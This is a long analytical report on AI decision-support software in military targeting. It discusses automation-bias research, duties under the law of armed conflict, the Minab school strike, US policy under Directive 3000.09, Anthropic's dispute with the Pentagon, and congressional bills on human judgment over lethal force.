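The West Point results suggest that training may help but don't show that it does. The cadets had lessons in AI and in military decision-making, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The academy had selected the cadets, and most were men, while most of the comparison group were women. The cadets were also better at the task and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technological knowledge and that most people still knew little about AI in 2025, but they say their study can't establish the cause.

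Once the researchers accounted for whether a person was a cadet, AI background made no detectable difference to whether people followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI were the reason for the gap between the groups, people who knew more should have followed wrong advice less within each group. This result doesn't refute the curve from the nine-country survey, because the statistical model tested for a steady rise or fall and could miss a rise followed by a fall. But it gives little reason to expect that a general course on AI would fix the problem. Researchers could settle the question by assigning training at random and testing both groups on the same aircraft.

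Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an AI output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, telling a reviewer that a target was "confirmed by three reports" may discourage them from reading the reports. A link to each report, with its date and original source, lets the reviewer check the evidence.

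Requiring reviewers to reach their own judgment first may reduce deference, but it doesn't prevent it. Participants in the aircraft, drone and moral-advice experiments all answered before seeing the advice, and many of them still changed their minds. In the drone task, they gave up their own answer in more than half of the disagreements. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, as people do when Maven or Lavender presents a target for approval, so deference in real targeting could be higher than in the experiments.

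There is some direct evidence from a much less serious task. Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people planned healthy meals with an AI's help. Interventions that made people think analytically, such as requiring time to think before the recommendation appears or showing it only when the person asks, reduced their overreliance on the AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying the same approach for decisions about lethal force.

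A reviewer's first judgment helps most when it rests on good evidence, since the people who resisted the robot's random advice were those who had been more confident in their own answers. At Minab, an analyst could have looked at a recent photograph of the building and written down what it was before seeing that the database listed it as military.

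## The duty to take precautions under the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires the people who plan an attack to check what they are attacking. How much they must check depends on the circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and doesn't mention software. When a targeting officer follows a machine's wrong recommendation and civilians die, lawyers have to decide whether the officer, the commander or the state broke the law.

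### What the treaty requires

Most of the written rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977.

| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Article 51(4) | Attackers must aim at a specific military objective and use weapons whose effects they can limit |
| Article 51(5)(b) | They may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" |
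| Article 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time" |
| Article 52(3) | In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a school, a house or a place of worship is civilian |
| Article 57(1) | Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians |
| Article 57(2)(a) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm |
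| Article 57(2)(b) | They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military |
| Article 82 | States must make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" |

Under Article 52(2), an object's status depends on its role at the time of the attack, so a building isn't a target just because it used to be a barracks. Article 57 covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack, so the analysts who build a target file share the duty to verify it. A commander who approves a strike in one minute may be relying on months of their work. Verification also has to come before the proportionality assessment, because a commander can't judge whether civilian harm would be excessive until somebody has found out who is in the building.

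Article 82 doesn't require a lawyer to look at every target, and none of these articles requires a human in the loop. In the United States, the rules on human judgment over weapons come from policy, mainly the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, the practices that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for the website Just Security, Orenstein (2026) writes that the definition of a military objective is widely recognised as custom and that the duty to take precautions is binding custom. Israel's Supreme Court applied the proportionality rule as custom in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, and held that when in doubt, the army must carefully verify a person's status before attacking. The United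 States long rejected the presumption in Article 52(3), but in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume civilian status.

### "Feasible" precautions and the reasonable commander

A precaution is usually defined as "feasible" if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition, which Human Rights Watch also relies on, comes from a 1996 protocol on landmines that both the United States and Israel have joined. A lieutenant with one drone and ten minutes therefore has to do less than a headquarters with satellites and a month. Orenstein argues that the data on a target must still, at a minimum, be reasonably current.

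Judges ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal put the test more precisely in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A commander who turns out to be wrong can still meet this test, but pointing to a military label on the screen isn't enough if he could easily have checked a recent photograph.

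Software changes which precautions are feasible. Twenty years ago, a commander might have had to wait days for an image taken the week before. If Maven can bring it up in seconds, a commander who doesn't look at it has ignored available information. Faster analysis could therefore raise the legal standard for a review.

Outsiders usually can't apply the test because it depends so much on what the decision-makers knew. The public can see the damage within hours of an attack but may wait years for the information the commander read. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after an attack that kills civilians.

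### Whether a hurried approval breaks the law

Whether a hasty attack is a breach depends on what the attacker did to verify the target and on what the target really was, not on haste alone.

| | The target was military | The target was civilian |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker did everything feasible to verify it | Lawful, if the expected civilian harm was not excessive | An honest mistake, which the United States regards as lawful |
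| The attacker did less | Breach of the duty to verify | Breach of the duty to verify and of the ban on attacking civilian objects |

States disagree most about how the law treats honest mistakes. Orenstein explains that the ban on attacking civilian objects is objective, so the target must actually be military, but that the United States accepts an attacker's reasonable, good-faith belief that it is.

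Carelessly approving a genuine military target still breaches Article 57, because the article governs planners' conduct. In practice, hardly anyone would investigate such a breach. A reviewer who approves 900 valid targets without looking at them breaks the rule each time, but will probably be questioned only after approving one that turns out to be a clinic.

Suppose a radar traces a shell back to a howitzer in an empty field, and the crew will drive off in two minutes. An officer who approves the return shot in 20 seconds has probably done everything feasible. Now suppose another officer approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds, hours before an aircraft will bomb the man's house. That officer left feasible checks undone, because there was time to find out whether the man still owned the phone the army was tracking and whether he was still at home. A third officer might spend an hour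 on a summary that repeats a ten-year-old label and still fail to verify the target.

A short review time is therefore evidence of a breach. How strong that evidence is depends on which further checks were possible and how burdensome they would have been. B.'s 20-second review time in Gaza is evidence of this kind. The 86 seconds between US strikes on the first day in Iran can't be used in the same way, because it doesn't measure how long a review took.

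### Time pressure that a military creates for itself

Fewer precautions are feasible when staff have to hurry, so it matters who made them hurry. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on context but says it is "not infinitely elastic". If a party chooses an AI-enabled method of attack that leaves its staff too little time to verify targets, it can't use the lack of time as an excuse. Human Rights Watch gives the example of ASGARD, a prototype British system that its makers presented as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The aim was to double the army's lethality, and no enemy had forced the army to work at that pace.

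The treaty doesn't state this rule explicitly, and Human Rights Watch supports its argument with treaty articles and scholarship, not a court ruling. But under a similar principle in the general law of state responsibility, a state can't excuse a breach by pleading force majeure (events beyond its control) if its own conduct caused the situation.

The argument's main difficulty is that attackers nearly always choose their own tempo, often for good military reasons. An air force that hits radars, command posts and missile launchers within the same hour may lose fewer pilots and give the enemy less time to hide the launchers. If every self-imposed deadline were illegitimate, most surprise attacks would be too. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so a commander can fairly treat a fast opening as one of the circumstances that determine which precautions are feasible.

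The two positions are easier to reconcile when applied target by target. Suppose a headquarters plans 1,000 strikes for the first day, and its staff have no time to recheck 50 of them. The commander then needs a reason to hit each of those 50 targets that day. He has one for a radar that would guide missiles towards incoming aircraft, but probably not for a storehouse, since his staff could postpone that strike to the third day and check the target in the meantime. On this reading, the need for a fast campaign excuses a skipped check only where waiting would have brought some disadvantage.

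A similar question arises about staff. Orenstein writes that feasibility depends partly on available resources, and decisions in Washington had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Human Rights Watch makes its argument only about time, and no treaty sets how many analysts a state must employ. Still, a government that let go the people who did the checking has a weak basis for arguing that checking was impracticable.

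### Speed, bias and proportionality by numbers

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to question the machine's recommendations. Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, doubt that reviewers will. Their 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examines the systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza and argues that speed, system error and cognitive bias can distort human oversight.

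Dorsey and Bo argue that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can displace people from legally significant decisions even when somebody still approves the strike. They therefore object to the common description of such software as a mere aid. Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, and many people normally share that duty. If software has done most of the planning, the person who approves the strike may be the only one left to carry it out.

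In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) accepts that decision-support software can help prevent violations, but warns of a further danger, that it may reduce the proportionality assessment to "mere numerical computations". In her view, AI continues an older trend. Militaries already use casualty models, blast-radius calculations and non-combatant casualty cut-off values, which are the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval.

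Suppose the cut-off is five, and two strikes are each expected to kill four civilians. One would destroy a launcher that is about to fire at a city. The other would kill a junior fighter asleep at home. A program that compares only expected deaths with the cut-off would pass both. Under Article 51, the first may well be lawful and the second excessive, because the first offers a much greater military advantage. Two Israeli officers described an allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant. Such an allowance fixes both the value of the target and the acceptable number of civilian deaths before anyone has looked at the house.

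Numerical limits can still protect people, as when the Israeli limit of five prevented some attacks on men at home. A low limit is useful provided that someone still asks whether a strike below it would justify the deaths it would cause.

### The case that fast targeting can be lawful

The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) presents the opposing view for counterfire, or shooting back at enemy artillery. Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard and a law student, wrote the article. The institute, part of West Point, published it without endorsing it. Enemy guns are military objectives by their nature, so it is usually easy to establish what the target is. It is harder to establish whether the gun is still there, because modern artillery moves soon after firing.

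Ezekannagha relies on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which lists available time among the factors that determine what a commander must do. In her reading, the law sets no minimum standard of precaution beyond what is feasible. A unit answering incoming fire may act on incomplete information if the commander judges that information in good faith. When staff use Maven for planned targets, they have more time, so more checks are feasible and the law requires more precautions.

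She also argues that using AI can itself be a precaution. Software that combines sensor data and intelligence reports can help a commander confirm what the target is or notice civilians nearby. She asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use such a system, once the army has supplied it, might breach the duty to assess available information in good faith. She concludes that AI-assisted counterfire "can be both faster and lawful", but only if units build compliance into their operations rather than leave it to be judged afterwards.

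Her conditions are fairly demanding. Units should regularly check that their targeting databases are current, name a responsible person at each level of command, and train operators to recognise flawed inputs. They should also specify who may change the no-strike list or the settings for estimating civilian harm. Operators must be able to edit or override the fire commands the system generates. If they can't, she writes, the system is effectively making the legal judgment, even if a human formally authorises the shot.

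The argument is convincing for a gun in an open field but weaker for one beside a block of flats, where someone has to estimate how many people are inside and the gun may move before they finish. It also contradicts Human Rights Watch less than it first seems to. Ezekannagha and Human Rights Watch both accept a short review when the enemy forces one, and both expect more review when there is more time. Ezekannagha doesn't address a commander who had time for more review but didn't use it.

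### How the rules apply to the Minab school

At Minab, the enemy's actions did not force a quick decision. The target was a fixed building that had been separate from the neighbouring naval base for about ten years. In March 2026, less than four weeks after the strike, Orenstein concluded that it probably broke the law in two ways.

Orenstein starts with the building's status. Once it had become a school, it no longer contributed to military action, and a wrong database entry couldn't change that, however confident its users were. On its face, a strike directed at such a building violates the rule of distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives. The US allowance for good faith covers only a reasonable belief, and he doubts that this one was reasonable.

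He treats the failure to verify as a separate breach. The change of use was visible in unclassified satellite images, and US forces had aerial access to the area. Relying on data that was years out of date is, in his words, "difficult to reconcile" with doing everything feasible. He argues that Central Command's officers, lawyers and commanders shared the duty to verify with the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the label, because US doctrine tells targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited code.

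The Pentagon's own manual supports Ezekannagha's argument. The precautions he quotes from it include reviewing "previously approved targets at reasonable intervals", for instance to see whether the enemy still uses the object. Staff did revalidate the Minab site, but if they only confirmed the old label, they didn't establish whether the enemy still used it.

The proportionality rule would have given the school little protection. An officer who believed the building was an empty military facility would have expected few civilian deaths and judged the strike proportionate. The presumption in Article 52(3) might not have helped either, since it applies only in case of doubt. When an official database and then a targeting system both firmly label a building as military, a reviewer is left with no doubt to resolve. Orenstein writes that software may have "laundered" the old error into the attack,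 giving it a false air of analytical confidence.

He also asks whether anyone reassessed the attack between missiles, since Article 57 requires attackers to stop once they learn that a target isn't military. He counted three strikes and wrote that the school was calling parents after the first. The survivor who spoke to Airwars said the first two were less than a minute apart. If she is right, the second missile was already in the air when the first hit, and the important decision was the earlier one, to fire several missiles at a building that nobody had rechecked.

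Officials have mostly addressed intent. Lawfare collected statements by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", according to Lotz (2026) in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. These statements may be true, and they matter for criminal guilt, but they don't establish that staff did everything feasible to find out what the building was.

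Calling the strike a human error does not settle the matter either. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that targeting systems shape how people process intelligence, so one can't neatly separate their errors from the software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly holds that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which soldiers and lawyers exercise judgment. Both points help to explain the mistake, but the legal duty still falls on the people who planned the attack, whichever tools they used.

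Iran also had duties. The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, asks why Iran would place a school next to a military facility. Amnesty International (2026) called on the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. But under Article 51(8), one side's failure to meet its duties doesn't release the other from its obligation to take precautions.

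### Negligence, recklessness and intent

A breach of the law of armed conflict is a war crime only if the person responsible had a guilty state of mind. Lawyers disagree about Minab mainly because they use different tests for that state of mind. A negligent officer should have noticed a risk but didn't. A reckless officer knew of a serious risk and went ahead. An officer who acts with intent and knowledge means to attack a building and knows it is civilian.

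Orenstein thinks a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, is unlikely to succeed. The treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school.

In September a UN fact-finding mission reached the opposite result with a lower threshold. It found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target, according to Lotz. As quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the news site Antiwar.com, the mission called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and held that US forces had acted wilfully, because recklessness was enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal had already counted recklessness as wilful in the Galić case. But the mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require,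 and it had no access to American files. It asked to meet US officials and received no reply.

The mission identified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, though some press reports described it as deliberately attacking a civilian building. The mission's label needs explaining, because a cruise missile aimed at one building is about as discriminate as a weapon can be. The mission seems to have reasoned that an attacker who hasn't properly verified a building isn't really directing the attack at a military objective. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

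### Who may be responsible

Whether the strike was unlawful is a separate question from who must answer for it. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum (2026) examine the evidence of a violation. Their second article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, addresses American accountability.

A commander can be guilty of a war crime he ordered, or of failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or "should have known" of them. Orenstein writes that the commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Statute applies the second of those tests to civilian superiors. The "should have known" test is a lower threshold, but it helps a prosecutor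 only if a subordinate committed a crime. If every officer below the commander honestly believed the label, there is no crime for him to answer for.

Orenstein thinks a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code is more realistic for the staff who reviewed the target. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But Orenstein notes that the article covers only uniformed personnel, so it wouldn't apply to civilian intelligence analysts or, presumably, the engineers who decided which warnings Maven displays.

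Prosecutors would also have to pick out one person from a long chain of people. The analyst can say that he updated a tool other people didn't read, the officer can say that the intelligence agency supplied the label, and the commander can say that his staff validated the target. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor accepted a similar defence, saying it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them wrong information. This defence would be harder to use if armed forces adopted Ezekannagha's proposal to name a person responsible for a system's data at each level, because that person would plainly have had the duty.

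A state remains responsible however it divides up the work. Under a rule that goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. It can be responsible for failing to verify a target without proof that any individual had a guilty mind. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims, though no one faced criminal charges.

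A state must also investigate, a duty Orenstein traces to customary law and the Pentagon's own instructions. He says a credible allegation is enough to trigger it. He also believes the findings on Minab must be made public, which is more contestable because states often keep targeting files secret. Enforcement is weak. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

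### Proving what a reviewer knew

Software makes a guilty mind harder to prove because it can lead a reviewer to honestly believe that a target is lawful. A reviewer who reads "military facility, confirmed" and approves a strike on a school doesn't know that the building is a school. He may not even be aware of a risk, and recklessness requires that awareness. His legal position is therefore stronger when the wrong recommendation is more persuasive.

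A published error rate complicates this defence. Abraham's sources said officers knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's names were wrong. An officer who approved 100 such names could be almost certain that some were not militants, even though each name was probably correct. Criminal courts usually judge one attack at a time, so they would usually consider the officer's 90 per cent belief about one man rather than the near certainty of errors in the list. Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it gives no percentage at which doubt begins. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against whoever approved the whole list and decided that it needed no further checks.

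Evidence that surfaced after Orenstein wrote may also change the analysis of Minab. He thought command responsibility unlikely unless someone had specifically warned the commanders that the building was misclassified. In July, CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated alerts that intelligence was out of date. Such an alert doesn't prove anyone knew about the school. But an officer who saw one for this target and dismissed it would have known that the label might be wrong, and a prosecutor could call that recklessness. The same officer would be harder to convict if the software had displayed no warning, so a military that wants to protect its staff from prosecution has a reason to leave such warnings out.

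## US rules on human judgment and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Neither the law of armed conflict nor the main US policy on the subject requires a person to approve every strike. The policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It seems not to cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets but isn't itself a weapon.

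### What Directive 3000.09 covers

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), "appropriate levels" of human judgment has never had a clear definition. This is partly deliberate, as a US government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can also exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding beforehand how, when, where and why to use it.

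The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that the operator has selected. With a supervised autonomous weapon, the operator can watch the attack and stop it. The directive also covers, but doesn't ban, fully autonomous weapons, which work without either safeguard. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

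The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to Maven. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks a commander's options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think officials have paid little attention to such software because they presume it leaves human judgment intact.

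The missile fired at a target Maven recommended is a weapon, though, and its classification depends on the human approval that critics doubt. It counts as semi-autonomous if a human operator selected its target. The directive sets no minimum for what selecting involves, so an officer who accepts a recommendation in 20 seconds without opening anything has presumably selected the target, just as one who first spends an hour with the original images clearly has.

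Applying the directive to Maven would still make a practical difference. The directive requires realistic testing, training in a system's limits, and a display that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon must be tested again if a software change alters how it operates. Had these rules applied to Maven, the dozens of changes that followed the Minab strike might have triggered a new test, and Congress could have asked about the results.

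No 2026 revision of the directive appears to be public. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Pentagon published a new AI strategy in January 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed". In ARI's reading, the department has decided that moving slowly is riskier than fielding systems before it has resolved questions about their safety, reliability and oversight. ARI traces this push across two administrations.

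"Wartime speed" refers to buying and installing software quickly, not approving strikes quickly. But rushing to buy and install a system can weaken human review of its recommendations. Reviewers need to know how often the system is wrong, and in what conditions, to decide which recommendations to doubt. That information comes from testing, which a hurried buyer is tempted to shorten.

### Anthropic's two refusals

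In February 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. It did not refuse decision support. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude was also part of Maven when the bombing of Iran began.

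According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic proposed for its contract. After Anthropic objected, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems, and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. By 9 March Anthropic had sued the Trump administration, according to an NBC News report that ARI cites.

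According to ARI, the Pentagon wanted to keep the model's full capabilities available and would not accept the company's guardrails. A reasonable argument for this position is that voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for its armed forces, but they cannot vote out a software company's leaders. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work during an operation, without a dispute over what the contract allows.

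The argument would be stronger if the law already settled the matter. In a June letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026) wrote that federal law does not clearly restrict the use of AI-enabled weapons to kill people without real human control. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, though he must tell the defence committees within 30 days. A contract clause would have been harder for the Pentagon to change alone.

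The dispute is less helpful for deciding where to draw the line. Anthropic's limit on weapons separates systems that attack by themselves from systems that advise a person. It would have allowed the role of B., the Israeli officer who described his work as a "stamp of approval", because a human approved each name. It would also have allowed the role of whoever approved the strike on the Minab school, if Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision. Neither of Anthropic's two conditions would have required anyone to look at a recent photograph of the building, even if the Pentagon had accepted both.

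In mid-July, Just Security still described the designation and the OpenAI contract as the outcome and mentioned no settlement. By then the Pentagon's AI chief had sworn that xAI's Grok was running inside Maven, so the military no longer depended on Claude. A ruling for either side might settle what a supplier can demand from the government, but it would not change what an officer sees on the screen when reviewing a target or how long the officer has to review it.

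### Whether a human approver lends false legitimacy

A limit that stops at fully autonomous weapons treats the human approver as the main safeguard. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, argues that this approval can make a strike look legitimate without making it any more careful. Rosa Villar is a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen. Her argument runs as follows:

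1. The law often requires a judgment about circumstances. A civilian who joins the fighting, for example, loses protection only while he takes part, so an officer has to know what the man is doing at the time.
2. Control and judgment are different. An operator has control if he can stop an attack in time. He exercises judgment if he works out whether the attack is lawful.
3. With an autonomous weapon, people make that judgment in advance and in general terms, before they know the situation in which the weapon will fire.
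4. With decision-support software, an algorithm picks out features that go together in the data and turns them into a target profile. The operator receives the profile without the context that gave the data its meaning.
5. His approval therefore adds no real legal assessment. But the public sees a human in charge and assumes that somebody has taken care to spare civilians.

Villar objects to software that generates the target profile, but she accepts that tools which only present gathered information leave human judgment intact, since users can still assess for themselves who or what is a lawful target.

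The best reply starts from that concession, because many real systems provide both conclusions and information. On Maven, the yellow box is the machine's conclusion and the picture beneath it is information. An analyst who studies the picture can reach his own view. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who also worry about these systems, imagine a case in which software ranks targets and shows the sources for each. One target prepares to move, and the only munition immediately available has a larger blast radius. The software updates its estimate of civilian harm, and the targeting officer, the commander and the judge advocate weigh the extra risk against the chance that the target escapes. This is the kind of contextual judgment that Villar says such software prevents.

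Without the software, they might also know less. ARI wants Congress to set legal limits on autonomous weapons, but accepts that AI can sort through far more data than a human staff could. It calls Maven the clearest example of automated recognition improving accuracy in a supporting role, but gives no figures, and the human analysts did better in the 2024 comparison reported by Bloomberg.

This reply is convincing for a radar or a howitzer, which is a military object whatever its crew is doing. It is much weaker for a man with a high Lavender score. Abraham's sources said officers didn't have to ask why the machine had picked someone, and they couldn't tell from the score whether his brother now had his phone. Villar is right about a reviewer who gets only the profile, but wrong to suggest that decision-support software must work that way. Whether her conclusion holds depends on what information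 beyond the profile the reviewer can open, and whether he has time to do so.

She also describes the turn to decision support as an attempt to win public acceptance for controversial weapons. The history of Maven suggests a simpler motive, since the project began because nobody had time to watch the drone video. Human approval can still reassure the public even if nobody planned it that way. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports one such reassurance from November, but an officer who taps "accept" without looking would satisfy an agreement worded that way.

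### Letters and a hearing in Congress

Democrats in both houses wrote to the Pentagon in March 2026. Senators including Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine, Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer sent Hegseth a letter on 11 March about the school bombing and other civilian casualties in Iran. Representative Sara Jacobs, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted a guarantee that "a human is in the loop in every decision to use lethal force", according to the news aggregator Newswav. The Pentagon says it already does this, so the guarantee alone would have changed little.

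In September, critics of the military's position put the objection to Congress directly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported from a hearing on 16 September at which witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. This appears to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but has no power to advance legislation. Its five witnesses were:

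- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Feldstein and Human Rights Watch had already criticised how little time fast targeting leaves for checks. The hearing's record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. But none of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon, Central Command or Palantir, so none could have told the members how long a US reviewer spent on a target in Iran.

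That information has to come from the Pentagon. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

### The Senate's bills

Senators introduced six relevant bills in 2026, most of them in May and June. Just Security compares them, and the table shows the provisions that most directly concern how people review targets.

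| Bill and sponsors | What it would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | The Pentagon sorts AI systems by how much human judgment they need |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements; operators check outputs against the law |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | A ban on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment, with a waiver if the system errs no more often than trained people |
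| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Uncertain or anomalous outputs go to a human for further review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | The Pentagon keeps records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | The Pentagon studies how AI affects the skills and performance of its staff |

Gillibrand's bill might have helped at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the software had warned that the intelligence was out of date, and the bill could have required a second check because of that warning. It would not have helped if the software had treated the old label as certain.

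To use Slotkin's waiver, the Pentagon would have to measure how often trained people make mistakes on similar tasks. That would be useful, because nobody has published that figure for Israeli analysts who built cases by hand, and for Maven the public has little beyond the 84 per cent accuracy of human analysts at recognising objects. But an error rate doesn't account for the number of strikes. Suppose a staff working by hand attacks 100 targets a day and gets five wrong. A system that gets 4 per cent wrong would pass the waiver's test, but if it attacks 1,000 targets a day, it gets 40 wrong.

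None of the bills sets out how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. Just Security also finds that they don't address the pace of AI-enabled campaigns, and that none systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI. Most require training but don't specify how it should counter automation bias.

### The defence authorisation bill

Congress usually turns such proposals into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Senate committee finished its own on 10 June.

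The Senate text draws heavily on the Coons-Reed bill and includes much of Kelly's. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep human authority over lethal force. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Commanders and operators must also be able to understand the context in which the system operates and ensure that the use of force is lawful.

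The first part of this definition fits a weapon better than it fits Maven. Software that only recommends targets does not use force, and any officer who can decline a recommendation can stop the strike. The requirement to understand the context is more demanding, but its effect depends on what the Pentagon accepts as understanding.

Other parts of the Senate text are more concrete, requiring systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and operators to train to question, override or disengage an AI system. The text bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and drops the waiver in Slotkin's bill. But according to the Arms Control Association, the text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigns performance checks to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut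 by two-thirds.

The Senate text would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Minab might not have been recorded there, because Maven may have worked as designed on a wrong database entry. Just Security notes that few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a machine.

The House version addresses the gap in Directive 3000.09 more directly. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policy to cover AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Jacobs championed this provision, which became section 1524. The updated policy would have to cover testing, human involvement and auditability (whether an investigator can later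 trace what happened).

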